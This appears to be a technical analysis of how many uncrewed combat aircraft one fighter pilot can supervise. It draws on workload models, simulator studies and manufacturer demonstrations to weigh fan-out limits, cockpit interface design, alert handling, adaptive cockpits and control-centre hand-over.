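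Neglect time also depends on the supervisor. Olsen and Goodrich noted that someone who distrusts an aircraft will check on it long before it needs help. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older formulas are too optimistic partly because they mix up what the robot can do with how the person chooses to divide attention. Measuring the two separately gave more accurate predictions in three experiments. Better software therefore won't raise fan-out by much if the pilot keeps checking the aircraft as often as before.

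### How many aircraft people have managed

Experts have supervised up to 15 uncrewed aircraft at once, but only when their sole task was to check that the aircraft were working properly. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, tested five experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. At first, the operators compared each aircraft's readings with a paper checklist. Monitoring five aircraft this way exhausted them within an hour, and they took 13 minutes on average to trace the cause of a fault.

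The researchers then marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, and eventually reduced each aircraft to a single icon on a map. The operators spotted most faults in about 5 seconds and managed 15 to 17 aircraft. When another display helped them find the cause of a fault, they managed only 10, because they spent more time investigating. This fits the formula, which gives a lower number when interactions take longer.

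Operators could handle far fewer aircraft when they also had to run the mission and point the cameras. Ten experts kept the camera locked on a moving vehicle for 42% of the time with two linked aircraft, compared with 31% with one. They then had to use three aircraft to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Only three finished the four-minute scenarios with some success, and the other seven gave up.

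In a later study by the same team, operators had tools that could, for example, make a camera repeat a path automatically. One person could then use three aircraft to watch a building and miss only 3% of the vehicles going in or out. With four aircraft, operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth. Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator could control no more than three aircraft.

*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020), a study of wildfire searches, suggests a somewhat higher limit. Five aerospace students directed a growing number of simulated aircraft over three ten-minute phases. They found three aircraft fairly manageable and more than six challenging. Their average workload rating rose from 2.9 in the first phase to 7.8 in the last, while their rating of their own situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 4.0.

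The search area also grew and the hardest phase always came last, so the extra aircraft were not the only cause. Still, Planke and colleagues observed that complexity rose much faster than the number of aircraft, because each new aircraft could interact with all the others. Going from three aircraft to six raises the number of pairs from 3 to 15.

*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) tested five professional military pilots in a helicopter simulator in Munich, whereas neither of the two studies above put its participants in a cockpit. The pilots used touchscreens to assign tasks to between one and seven uncrewed aircraft. From time to time they were told to look at a particular aircraft, and the researchers used eye tracking to measure how long they took to find it on the map. A pilot who already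 knows where the aircraft is should look straight at it instead of searching.

| Uncrewed aircraft | Responses | Median time to find the aircraft | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that pilots keep track of far fewer aircraft than the expected five to seven. They based it on performance that seemed to decline between two and three aircraft, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the median with four aircraft was almost as short as with two. The pilots also started with one aircraft and received the others gradually, so they had had more practice by the time they had seven.

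When pilots were less sure of a position, they often looked at the wrong aircraft first, especially one they had just used. These mistakes are more informative than the search times, because a search lasting a fraction of a second hardly affects a time budget, while giving a command to the wrong aircraft could affect it more.

The closest evidence on fighter pilots comes from a computer model. Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, used video of nine former military pilots who had each flown a simulated fighter and commanded three uncrewed aircraft against four enemies. They timed each task and gave it a standard score for the seeing, hearing, thinking and movement it required. Their model added up the scores of the tasks the pilot did at the same time. They took a total above 60 to mean that the pilot was overloaded or close to it.

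The average workload score was 42.3 with the uncrewed aircraft and 33.8 without them. In a typical run, the score went above 60 twice, both times when a radio call came in. During one of these peaks, the pilot also had to scan the surroundings, navigate and check whether a target had been destroyed. The pilot would be overloaded in the middle of the fight, even though the average looks manageable.

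The uncrewed aircraft made the team much more effective. On average, 1.6 of the four enemies survived, compared with 3.8 when the pilot fought alone. But this comparison overstates their benefit, because a lone fighter would rarely take on four opponents. The model also left out instrument checks, unexpected events and the physical strain of hard turns. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that including these would probably have raised the workload further.

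In a related thesis, *Human Performance Modeling*, Andrews (2020) concluded that a pilot could command up to three uncrewed aircraft at an acceptable workload by mixing detailed steering commands with broader orders. But the original experiment also used three, so the result supports that number under favourable conditions without showing that a fourth would be too many.

### Why ground results do not carry over to a cockpit

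A fighter pilot lacks the ground operator's large screens, colleagues and undivided attention. Radio calls keep interrupting, and the pilot may have to turn hard while giving a command. The pilots in the Munich experiment had a realistic cockpit but did not have to fly while they directed the uncrewed aircraft, so their results are closer to those of a second crew member than to those of a pilot flying alone.

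Delays also matter more in air combat. A drone watching a building can usually circle until the operator returns, but in air combat a short delay may make an order useless. A neglect time that is acceptable on the ground may therefore be much too long in the air.

The ground results may be too pessimistic in one respect. Porat's operators had to watch live video most of the time, which probably limited them to two or three aircraft. If software searches the images and shows the pilot only the few that matter, the pilot has less to do for each aircraft. A designer can't just multiply control-room results by 40%, because both the task and the available attention are different.

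### Are three to eight aircraft per fighter realistic?

Proposals ranged from three to eight CCAs per fighter, but Trevithick noted that it was still unclear in December 2026 how many the US Air Force expected one person to manage.

The formula can also be used to calculate how long each aircraft must work alone for one pilot to supervise a given number. With interactions of 50 seconds and waits of 20, the pilot in the example could supervise three aircraft if each worked alone for 140 seconds at a time, slightly longer than the assumed 120. For eight aircraft, each would have to work alone for 490 seconds, or more than eight minutes. That might be possible on a quiet patrol but is hard to imagine in a fight that changes within seconds.

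Three aircraft is therefore a reasonable goal for a pilot who directs each one separately. The workload model supports it, provided that radio calls don't interrupt the pilot at the wrong moment. The evidence for eight is much weaker. Some ground operators have managed eight to twelve highly automated vehicles, but none of the experiments described here had a pilot fly a fighter while directing eight aircraft individually.

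A ratio can also be misleading, because a fighter pilot accompanied by eight aircraft may not supervise each one individually. The pilot might direct them as two groups of four, or operators elsewhere might supervise some of them. Before accepting a proposed ratio, a planner should ask how many separate aircraft or groups the pilot must direct at the busiest moment.

### Ways to close the gap

The reconnaissance pilot has four aircraft but can supervise only two or three. Several methods can close this gap, but each has drawbacks.

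| Remedy | Change in the example | Resulting fan-out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer aircraft | The pilot keeps two | 2.7 aircraft, which is enough | Less of the area searched, or less warning |
| Grouping | Two pairs, with 30 s of full attention per interaction | 2.3 pairs | Less knowledge and control of each aircraft |
| More autonomy | Each aircraft works alone for 210 s | 4.0 aircraft | More decisions that nobody checks |
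| Second crew member | Full attention, so 20 s per interaction | 4.0 aircraft | A two-seat fighter and another trained person |

**Grouping** aircraft gives the largest increase in how many one person can supervise. Aircraft 1 and 2 could search as a pair, with the radar aircraft sending vehicle positions directly to the camera aircraft, while Aircraft 3 and 4 form a support pair. An order to a pair may take longer than an order to one aircraft, but the pilot supervises two pairs instead of four separate aircraft.

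The students in the wildfire study tended to have better situation awareness when they managed the aircraft as teams. Some refused to use teams because they found the automation too opaque or unreliable. Even those who used them sometimes had to deal with a single aircraft, for example to fix a fault or pinpoint a fire, and did not always notice when this was necessary. Perkins likewise found that large numbers of aircraft had to be commanded in groups, but that this made individual aircraft harder to observe and direct. Grouping suits the search in the example better than a strike by Aircraft 4, where the pilot needs to know which aircraft is about to act.

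More autonomy can lengthen neglect time or shorten interactions, and task-based guidance helps with both. One person can supervise four aircraft if each can work alone for 210 seconds instead of 120, or if each interaction takes 8 seconds of full attention instead of 20.

Broad orders reduce workload mainly because each one replaces many detailed ones. In the model by Andrews and colleagues, a broad order such as "attack target" scored 6.6 for workload, only slightly less than the 7.3 for a detailed order such as "turn left".

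Some of the gain may disappear because the pilot has to catch up on decisions the aircraft made on its own. If catching up takes an extra 10 seconds of full attention, fan-out with the longer neglect time falls from 4 to 3.2. Pilots with less to do can also still miss problems. Even Cummings and Mitchell's veto group overlooked aircraft that needed attention.

**A second crew member** adds attention without giving more decisions to software. In the example, a person who only supervises brings fan-out back to four. This is the most direct remedy when the pilot is suddenly attacked, because the second person can keep supervising while the pilot defends the fighter. But it doesn't help an air force that plans to use the single-seat F-22, and it puts another person in danger.

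Operators who share a mission also have to coordinate. Porat and colleagues compared teams in which each operator had one aircraft with a single operator who had as many aircraft as the whole team, plus extra tools. With two aircraft, the team did no better than the single operator. With three, the team missed 1% of vehicles, compared with the single operator's 3%, but reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8%. The team also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, while the single operator took three and a half.

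Splitting the work by role is closer to what a two-seat fighter crew does. In another of their experiments, one person drove a slow ground robot along a border fence while another watched the fence through its camera. People who did both jobs alone took 9 seconds to identify a hazard and missed 5% of hazards, while pairs took 3 seconds and missed 2%. Only six people took part in the two-person version and three in the other, so the exact numbers mean little. The pairs also had trouble coordinating, because the robot kept moving while the observer was telling the driver to stop. A fighter crew would have the same trouble whenever the pilot turned hard while the person behind was giving an order.

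**Using fewer aircraft** is the simplest remedy. If the pilot can't keep up with a fourth aircraft, it may contribute little, as happened with the operators who ignored theirs. It can even make the team less effective by taking the pilot's attention away from the other three. But the air force wanted uncrewed aircraft for their numbers, and a smaller team has fewer aircraft left to cover for a loss. In the example, leaving out Aircraft 3 would spare the pilot some work but remove the warning of air defences that protects the rest.

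For a single-seat fighter, it makes sense to start with two uncrewed aircraft, or two pairs if the software can coordinate them reliably, and to add more only after pilots have managed the larger number in a simulator while flying and fighting. The test should include the minutes when the pilot can't attend to any of them. Even two are too many if they do something dangerous or useless during that time.

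## Designing the cockpit interface to prevent information overload

In December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey warned about drowning people in data when discussing the interface between the pilot and the uncrewed aircraft. Trevithick reports that he said mental load was already overwhelming operators in general, and he expected the CCA programme to bring in data from almost every kind of sensor. He wanted the interface to work like a phone, which has very complex electronics but responds to a touch. Phones also interrupt their owners throughout the day, so an interface that is just as easy to use could still distract pilots.

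Overload in a cockpit has several causes. There may be so much data that the pilot can't find the part that matters. There may be so many interruptions that the pilot keeps losing track of another task. Or an order may need so many steps that the pilot takes too long to enter it after deciding what to do.

Fixing one display problem can make another worse. Moving fuel figures into a menu reduces clutter but adds a step for a pilot who wants them. Replacing the figures with a low-fuel alert removes data but adds an interruption. Putting everything on one large screen saves steps but brings back the clutter. A designer therefore has to find out what is slowing pilots down before changing the display.

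### What to show, and when

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a fighter display, designed at the German Aerospace Center, that sorts information into levels of detail worked out with military pilots. The top level is a single figure, the expected chance that the mission will succeed. The second level has two figures, one for how well the plan meets the objectives and one for how much risk it carries. The third level is a set of icons. Some cover tasking, timing and use of resources, and others cover the risk of an accident and the risk to the fighter, its uncrewed aircraft and other friendly aircraft.

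These three levels stay on the screen. Details such as weapon performance, engines and hydraulics are on two lower levels, which the pilot opens when needed. An icon is light grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one.

The design is a compromise between two older approaches: showing everything all the time, and a "dark" display that shows only departures from normal. The dark display keeps the screen clean, but an empty screen can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the data has stopped arriving.

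The figure at the top, the plan's chance of success, could hide a serious risk. In one illustration, a plan with 60% compliance with its objectives and 80% risk gets a 40% chance of success. That would be consistent with averaging the 60% compliance and the 20% left after subtracting the risk from 100%. If the software did work that way, a plan with 100% compliance and 100% risk would score 50%, the same as a plan with 50% compliance and 50% risk. A pilot who looked only at the top figure could not tell the two plans apart.

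Airline and drone pilots have used related displays in simulators, where they identified abnormal states accurately and found the layout clear. Ernst and colleagues plan an evaluation with fighter pilots next, so for now there is better evidence for the colours and icons than for the whole display in a fighter cockpit.

In the reconnaissance example, whose details remain invented, a designer might divide the information like this:

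| When the pilot sees it | Information |
|---|---|
| Always | Each aircraft's position, heading and task; the age of its last message; any decision waiting for the pilot |
| Only on change | A new radar, a changed route, a possible launcher, a fault that affects the task |
| On request | Exact fuel, live camera pictures, engine readings, the full schedule |

The display shows the age of the last message because the link can be lost. If jamming cuts off Aircraft 2, its symbol may stay on the map at its last reported position. At 0.25 kilometres per second, the aircraft could be 15 kilometres from that position after a minute, and a pilot who didn't know the symbol was old would plan as if the aircraft were still there.

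If a display shows information only when something changes, the pilot relies on the software to detect the change. TWZ reported in 2022 that Lockheed Martin favoured an extreme version of this approach, in which uncrewed aircraft do most of their work in the background and alert the pilot only when a tactical question needs an answer. This removes most of the data, but the pilot may have to answer without knowing what led up to the question.

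### Merging what several aircraft see

Four aircraft can report the same lorry four times. Software can merge these reports, but it first has to determine whether they describe the same object.

Suppose the radar on Aircraft 2 places a vehicle 12,000 metres east of a reference point, with a typical error of 100 metres. The camera on Aircraft 1 places a vehicle at 12,150 metres, with a typical error of 50 metres. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference between the two reports is √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres. The actual difference, 150 metres, is only 1.3 times that, so the reports could easily describe the same vehicle.

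The software then averages the positions and gives the more accurate report more weight. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the error, so the camera counts four times as much as the radar:

merged position = (12,000 + 4 × 12,150) ÷ 5 = 12,120 metres

The pilot sees one symbol instead of two. The typical error of its merged position is about 45 metres, slightly less than the camera's alone.

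Merging can also expose a hidden fault. In the example, jamming of satellite navigation could shift everything that Aircraft 2 reports by two kilometres. If the shift is to the east, the radar places the vehicle at 14,000 metres, 1,850 metres from where the camera places it. That gap is more than 16 times the typical error, so the software keeps two vehicles on the map. If several vehicles reported by Aircraft 2 have a duplicate two kilometres to the west, the likely cause is a navigation fault. The pilot then needs one alert about Aircraft 2's position instead of a map showing all the duplicates.

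The opposite mistake, merging two objects into one symbol, is harder to spot. If a fuel lorry and a missile launcher are parked 100 metres apart, the software may show them as a single launcher. The pilot should therefore be able to open any symbol and see which aircraft contributed to it, and should have to do so before anyone uses a weapon.

### Ranking and delaying alerts

Designers can use the time budget to rank alerts by how long each can wait before it becomes useless, which is the time available minus the time needed. Aircraft 3's request to escape the enemy fighter could wait 15 seconds, while the proposal to attack a parked launcher could wait more than nine minutes. The pilot should therefore see Aircraft 3's request first, even though the attack is the graver decision.

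An alert's importance should determine whether it may interrupt the pilot, and the time left before it expires should determine when. If alerts were ranked only by time left, trivial ones that expire soon would appear before important ones that expire later.

Alerts that can wait take less of the pilot's time when they are handled together. Under management by exception, the four aircraft sent four notices every two minutes, and each took 3 seconds to read. If the pilot also needs 5 seconds after each interruption to pick up the earlier task, separate notices take 4 × (3 + 5) = 32 seconds out of every 120, while a single batch takes 4 × 3 + 5 = 17. Some of the batched news will be nearly two minutes old, so batching suits fuel reports and finished searches better than threats. Hocraffer and Nam, who reviewed 27 papers on supervising drone swarms, also advised against frequent task switching,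 as Ernst and colleagues note.

For *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, Schwerd and Schulte interviewed eight German Air Force fighter pilots about the decisions they make and the information they need for each. They then built 12 kinds of alert into a cockpit simulator and tested them with three fighter pilots on missions that included directing uncrewed aircraft. The pilots liked the alerts overall, especially the marks on the tactical map. But they disliked alerts about things they felt they should already know, and wanted alerts only when they had to act.

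When workload was high, the three pilots ignored the alerts, and some could not remember them afterwards. The sample is too small to show how often this would happen, but the result casts doubt on any plan that relies on alerts to help an overloaded pilot.

### Showing what an aircraft will do, and why

When an uncrewed aircraft changes its plan, the display can show what the aircraft will do next, why, and how reliable the software estimates its data to be. A pilot can quickly read the intended route as a dotted line on the map, but the reason requires a few words or another symbol.

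Confidence scores are harder to use. A label such as "launcher, 70%" is accurate only if about seven in ten vehicles with that label turn out to be launchers. Even an accurate percentage is useful only if it changes what the pilot does. If the pilot is going to look at the camera picture anyway, the percentage adds unnecessary reading.

A calculation can help designers decide whether to show the reason for an uncrewed aircraft's action every time. If the reason takes 2 seconds to read and saves 5 seconds whenever the pilot would otherwise have had to work it out, always showing it saves time overall only if the pilot would have been puzzled more than 2 ÷ 5 = 40% of the time. A sudden turn away from the search area would probably puzzle the pilot that often, but a small detour around a cloud probably wouldn't, so its reason can stay hidden until the pilot asks. The calculation covers only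 time, and a reason that exposes a dangerous mistake may be worth reading even if it rarely does so.

Simulator experiments give some support both to explaining the system to pilots and to keeping its messages short. In another experiment, Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, gave ten pilots automatic alerts without telling them what triggered them. Some complained that they did not always understand why an alert had come, and lost trust after a few that seemed unnecessary. The three fighter pilots, by contrast, received a full explanation before they flew and accepted the system well, but they criticised messages that contained a lot of information.

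The two groups differed in experience and had different alerts, so the explanation may not be the reason for the better reception. Neither experiment compared the same alert with and without a reason on the screen. Cummings and Mitchell's study of mission schedules also gives reason for caution, because forecasts of busy periods led people under pressure to make more work for themselves. The safest conclusion is that pilots should learn the general rules on the ground, where they have time to read, and that an alert in flight should add only the particular cause, such as "missile radar".

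For slower decisions, comparing plans side by side can explain more than a sentence. Ernst and colleagues give the example of eight uncrewed aircraft attacking an airfield when a missile system appears near the runway. The display shows the current plan next to two alternatives, using the same icons for each. One plan might offer a better chance against the target, while another loses fewer aircraft. Software can't choose between them without knowing which outcome the commander values more, and the display makes the trade-off visible. A pilot could use such a comparison with several minutes to spare, but not with 28 seconds.

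### Tablet, large display, stick or voice

Tablets are common in demonstrations mainly because they are easy to add. In 2021, TWZ's *Here’s How Fighter Pilots Could Control “Loyal Wingmen” Via A Tablet* described how a tablet on the pilot's thigh could bring drone control to existing jets quickly and cheaply. Raytheon engineers told TWZ the following year that handing a pilot a tablet was faster than upgrading the aircraft's avionics software, but conceded that pilots do not want something else to look at.

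Michael Atwood, a vice president of General Atomics, had flown in a jet with a tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about another aircraft, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. This admission deserves more weight than most company statements because his company sells the drones.

Looking down is risky at a fighter's speed. At 250 metres per second, a pilot who spends 8 seconds on a tablet flies two kilometres without looking out. BAE Systems test pilot Andrew Mallery-Blythe said in the company's July 2026 briefing, *The rapid evolution of Typhoon*, that a few seconds of misplaced attention when firing short-range rockets can leave a pilot ten miles behind the target instead of two or three (Baulkwill, 2026).

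An American demonstration in the spring of 2026 did not test this problem, because the F-35 involved stayed on the ground. Its pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20 drone during the drone's flight of three and a half hours, according to Autonodyne, which makes the tablet's software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, citing a General Atomics statement, reports that the pilot sent manoeuvres and new coordinates by satellite and received the drone's position, altitude and speed.

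Atwood called the event "the beginning of operational readiness" for CCAs, a manufacturer's claim that the demonstration only partly supports. The link and the software worked, but the pilot had no aircraft to fly, so the demonstration could not show whether the tablet would be manageable in the air.

A tablet takes less of a pilot's attention when each order covers a whole task. In the F-22 flight of February 2026, Autonodyne's interface accepted both whole-task orders and commands for single manoeuvres, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*.

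BAE is working on a different arrangement for the Typhoon, a European fighter. One large display would replace the current three screens, and the pilot would send simple commands with the buttons already on the stick and throttle. In BAE's scenario, two Typhoons work with four uncrewed aircraft off the Scottish coast. A pilot draws a rectangle on the display and presses a button, which authorises the uncrewed aircraft to attack anything that enters that area.

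Authorising weapons with one drawing instead of a series of separate approvals is efficient, but it can make many decisions look like a single small one. Whether anyone should authorise weapons that way is a question for law and command, however convenient the interface is.

Mallery-Blythe said the large display makes everything available at the top level with very little zooming or button-pressing, whereas Ernst and colleagues hide the lower levels to avoid clutter. BAE is describing its own concept work, in which low workload is an aim. Newdick (2026), in *Typhoons Paired With CCA Fighter Drones Armed With Meteor Missiles*, reports that the components have been tested in a Typhoon simulator. Janes adds that Mallery-Blythe flew the simulator for the demonstration himself, and a practised company pilot is less likely than most to struggle with the display.

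The concept matters more for Britain than for air forces that plan to put a drone controller in a second seat. The Royal Air Force has been getting rid of two-seat Typhoons, as Newdick notes, so the interface has to handle more of the tasks that a second crew member would otherwise do.

Voice commands leave the pilot's eyes and hands free. Steve Fino, a Raytheon engineer and former F-15 pilot, told TWZ that recognising a pilot's orders should be easier than recognising everyday speech, because pilots use a small vocabulary set out in a tactics manual. He acknowledged that an excited pilot might not use the exact words and that poor communications could also cause trouble.

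If speech-recognition software gets each word right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole five-word order right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Reading each order back for confirmation would catch many of the mistakes, but it would take time and compete with the radio, which already caused the workload peaks in Andrews and colleagues' model.

| Input | Suits | Main problem |
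|---|---|---|
| Thigh or mounted tablet | Planning tasks in quiet periods | The pilot looks away from the flight and needs a free hand |
| Large cockpit display | Drawing areas and comparing plans | Costly to fit, and touching the right spot is hard in a hard turn |
| Stick and throttle buttons | Urgent answers such as a veto | Few buttons, each of which may do several things |
| Voice | Short, standard orders | Recognition errors and clashes with the radio |

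No single input device suits every order a pilot gives to an uncrewed aircraft. A sensible cockpit would let the pilot draw a search area on the large display and veto a manoeuvre with a thumb control. Cropsey wanted trial and error to happen in simulators before anyone risked a life. This is practical for an interface, as long as the test pilots also have to fly and fight in the simulator while using it.

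### Cockpits that adapt to the pilot

An adaptive interface estimates the pilot's state and adjusts what it shows or how much it automates, whereas a fixed display works the same way for a pilot on a quiet patrol as for one under attack.

Schwerd and Schulte's experiment with ten pilots used eye tracking to estimate what the pilot knew. Cameras followed the pilot's gaze. Whenever it rested on an instrument, the software recorded the value on display as the value the pilot had in mind. It then compared this with the current value:

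deviation = 1 − e^(−|current value − last value seen| ÷ c)

Here c is a difference large enough to matter for the task, such as 30 knots of airspeed or 200 feet of altitude. The deviation is zero just after the pilot looks at the instrument, then rises towards one as the reading moves away from what the pilot saw. If the airspeed has changed by 30 knots, the deviation is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. Once the deviation for speed had stayed above 0.6 for two seconds, a computer voice spoke a keyword such as "speed".

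Five of the ten pilots were professionals. Each flew a simulated fast jet for 30 minutes without the alerts and then 30 minutes with them. The pilots had to hold a route, altitude and speed while simulated gusts disturbed the aircraft about 3.5 times a minute.

| What changed | Average time to notice, without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.93 s | 0.83 s |
| Speed | 1.25 s | 1.09 s |
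| Route | 1.01 s | 1.70 s |
| A system warning | 3.96 s | 1.23 s |
| A new message | 7.93 s | 3.18 s |

The alerts helped mainly by shortening the occasional long lapse. The standard deviation of the time to notice a warning fell from 11.9 seconds to 0.9. Each condition had only 20 warnings, so a few lapses strongly affect these numbers. The drop in speed errors was statistically significant, but the improvement in altitude was not.

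Route tracking got worse, though not significantly. Schwerd and Schulte suggest that alerts about speed and altitude distracted the pilots, or that pilots had learned to ignore the route alert because it often came when they were on course. The software checked only whether the pilot had looked at a value, not whether anything was wrong with it.

Most of the pilots found the alerts helpful and reasonably frequent but rated them low for trust and transparency. Some who were already busy became more stressed. The session with alerts always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The experiment is fair evidence that such alerts can catch lapses of attention. But it compared them only with no help at all, so it doesn't show that they work better than a simpler warning that sounds whenever the aircraft strays too far from its target speed.

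Heilemann and Schulte, in *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System in Manned Unmanned Teaming*, tested a system that could give the pilot a hint, simplify the planning task or take it over. German Air Force pilots directed several uncrewed aircraft in a simulator and faced four kinds of threat.

The pilots disliked strong intervention when the threat was low. When a threat endangered both the fighter and the uncrewed aircraft, they rated simplification and takeover very positively, and the time between the threat appearing and the order for countermeasures fell drastically. The system shortened understanding, deciding and input, which take up 18 of the 22 seconds in the pilot's time budget. These results don't prove that the countermeasures were right, but they suggest that pilots will accept a takeover when they can see the reason for it.

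### Misreading the pilot and surprising the pilot

An adaptive cockpit that misjudges the pilot may add to the pilot's workload. Eye tracking shows where someone looked, but people sometimes look at a thing without taking it in. Schwerd and Schulte also note that the instruments in their simulator were widely spaced. On a tactical map, where symbols sit close together, the cameras may not be accurate enough to tell which symbol the pilot looked at.

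Pilots make another kind of error when they rightly give one demanding task their full attention and stop looking at everything else. In the trial with three fighter pilots, the system raised more alerts at these moments, when the pilots were least able to use them. Schwerd and Schulte propose holding the alerts until the pilot has finished the task, or interrupting much more forcefully if the matter is critical.

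Physiological measurements might reveal workload more directly, but they are not yet reliable. In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021), 14 volunteers flew simulated search and rescue missions with three drones. They held a heading, remembered radio channels and searched pictures from the drones for people. Each flew two easier and two harder eight-minute missions. In the harder ones, their heart rates rose, the intervals between beats became more regular and their pupils widened.

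Singh and colleagues then trained software to tell the two levels of workload apart from heart, brain and eye signals. It was right 74.8% of the time when they drew the training and test data at random from the whole session. When they trained it on the beginning of the session and tested it on the end, as a real cockpit would require, its best accuracy was 59.6%. Guessing would be right about half the time. When they tested it on a person whose data it had not been trained on, its accuracy was 59.8%.

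Suppose the reconnaissance pilot is overloaded for 8 of the 40 minutes and the software checks once a minute. If it is right 60% of the time in either state, it detects about 5 of the 8 overloaded minutes. It also declares an overload in about 13 of the other 32, so only 5 of its roughly 18 interventions come when the pilot needs them. Even at 75% accuracy, it would raise 8 false alarms for every 6 correct ones. Hard turns and fear also raise a pilot's heart rate, so these measurements may be less reliable in a fighter than in a quiet laboratory.

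The other objection is that the cockpit may change unexpectedly. A pilot who reaches for a button that has just moved loses more time than the simplification saved. Schwerd and Schulte cite research by Dorneich and colleagues in which aviation professionals rated low transparency and predictability as the main risk of adaptive systems on the flight deck.

Pilots may also come to depend on spoken messages. Some of the three fighter pilots stopped watching one display because they expected the messages to tell them what was on it. Anyone installing such a system has to consider what happens when a message doesn't come.

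These objections are reasons to adapt the interface to the situation more than to the pilot's body. A pilot can learn, predict and check a rule that simplifies the display when a missile battery tracks the fighter, but not one that simplifies it when the pilot's heart rate suggests stress. Eye tracking is useful for smaller changes, such as leaving out a spoken alert for something the pilot has probably just seen. Where a wrong guess could do serious harm, the buttons should stay where they are and the pilot should choose when to call for help.

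### One alert, presented badly and then well

In the reconnaissance example, a missile radar switches on 32 kilometres ahead of Aircraft 2. As before, this leaves 28 seconds, which is enough for a veto. Sensing, the radio link and the turn itself take 13 of those seconds, so the pilot has 15 seconds after the alert arrives to stop the turn the software proposes.

The software proposes a turn to the south. A minute earlier, the control centre told the pilot by radio about a second missile battery in that direction, but nobody has yet put it on the team's map, so the software's proposal does not account for it.

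In the bad version, five messages reach a tablet on the pilot's thigh at almost the same moment, with the same tone and in the same white text:

- Aircraft 3 has detected a radar, with its frequency and bearing.
- Aircraft 2 has a threat warning.
- Aircraft 1 will stop receiving vehicle positions from Aircraft 2.
- Aircraft 4 has 60% of its fuel left.
- Aircraft 2 proposes a new route, listed as coordinates.

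Only the last of the five messages needs an answer, but the pilot reads the other four first, then has to open the map and zoom in to find the coordinates.

In a well-designed interface, a voice says "Two, missile radar", and a single alert appears on the main display. A fixed inset on the map, reserved for urgent alerts, shows Aircraft 2, the new radar's range, a dotted line for the proposed turn south and a countdown. A fainter line shows the alternative turn north, which the pilot can select instead by pressing one button on the stick.

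| Pilot's step | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 s | 4 s |
| Finding the message that needs an answer | 8 s | 0 s |
| Bringing the route up on the map | 5 s | 0 s |
| Checking for an obvious mistake | 3 s | 3 s |
| Pressing the button | 3 s | 1 s |
| Total | 23 s | 8 s |

With the bad version, the pilot is still opening the map when the 15 seconds run out, and Aircraft 2 turns towards the second battery. A pilot using the good version sees the dotted line going south, remembers the radio call and presses the button with 7 seconds left.

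The northern route matters as much as the quick display. If rejecting the turn only kept Aircraft 2 on its old course, the aircraft would fly into range of the first battery. A veto on an escape manoeuvre needs a safe alternative, which the software has to work out before it raises the alert.

The interface holds the fuel report and the message about Aircraft 1 in a list. Once Aircraft 2 has turned, the interface silently notifies the pilot that part of the southern half will go unwatched for four minutes and suggests sending Aircraft 1 to cover it. It waits for the pilot's consent because a short delay does little harm.

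If an enemy fighter has the pilot's full attention, the pilot may not respond even to the good alert, and Aircraft 2 will turn south. No display can fix that, but the control centre could have prevented it by putting the second battery on the shared map when it made the radio call. Avoiding the battery would then not have depended on the pilot's memory.

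## Organising control centres and handing over control

A control centre can take over some of the work that overloads a fighter pilot. Its operators have larger screens and no aircraft to fly, and they can ask a colleague to check a picture they are unsure of or hand over to a fresh shift. A command aircraft offers many of the same advantages, though its cabin is smaller.

The main drawback is distance. A ground station often can't reach an uncrewed aircraft directly, because the Earth's curve gets in the way. A common approximation for the longest direct radio link is:

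range in kilometres = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A 10-metre mast can reach an aircraft at 10,000 metres up to about 425 kilometres away. Two aircraft at that height can reach each other up to 824 kilometres apart, which is a good reason to put battle managers in a radar aircraft.

In the reconnaissance example, which still uses invented numbers, the control centre is 400 kilometres behind the fighter, and the search area begins 80 kilometres beyond the fighter. The centre can therefore talk to the fighter but needs a relay or a satellite to reach the searching aircraft. A satellite 36,000 kilometres up adds only about half a second to a question and its answer. This delay hardly matters when a person needs 22 seconds to respond, and it is a much smaller problem than losing the link.

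An operator in the control centre also sees only what arrives over the links. The pilot may hear tension on the radio or watch an enemy formation split up, but the operator's map can look calm either because nothing is happening or because updates haven't arrived.

### Long watches and sudden peaks

In February 2026, one operator directed General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype from the ground for more than four hours. GA-ASI, the General Atomics company that builds it, reports that the operator switched on the autonomy software from a console and that the aircraft then carried out the operator's commands accurately. *GA-ASI YFQ-42A CCA Flight Milestone* (2026), a reprint of the company's release, calls the flight the aircraft's first semi-autonomous mission. RTX (2026), whose Collins Aerospace business supplied the software, adds that the test paired the aircraft with crewed fighters.

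These are the manufacturers' accounts of their own products. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) is a news report, but it closely follows RTX's account. The flight is reasonable evidence that one person can direct one such aircraft for hours. Judging how hard the work was would require independent figures on how many commands the operator sent and how often the software needed correcting.

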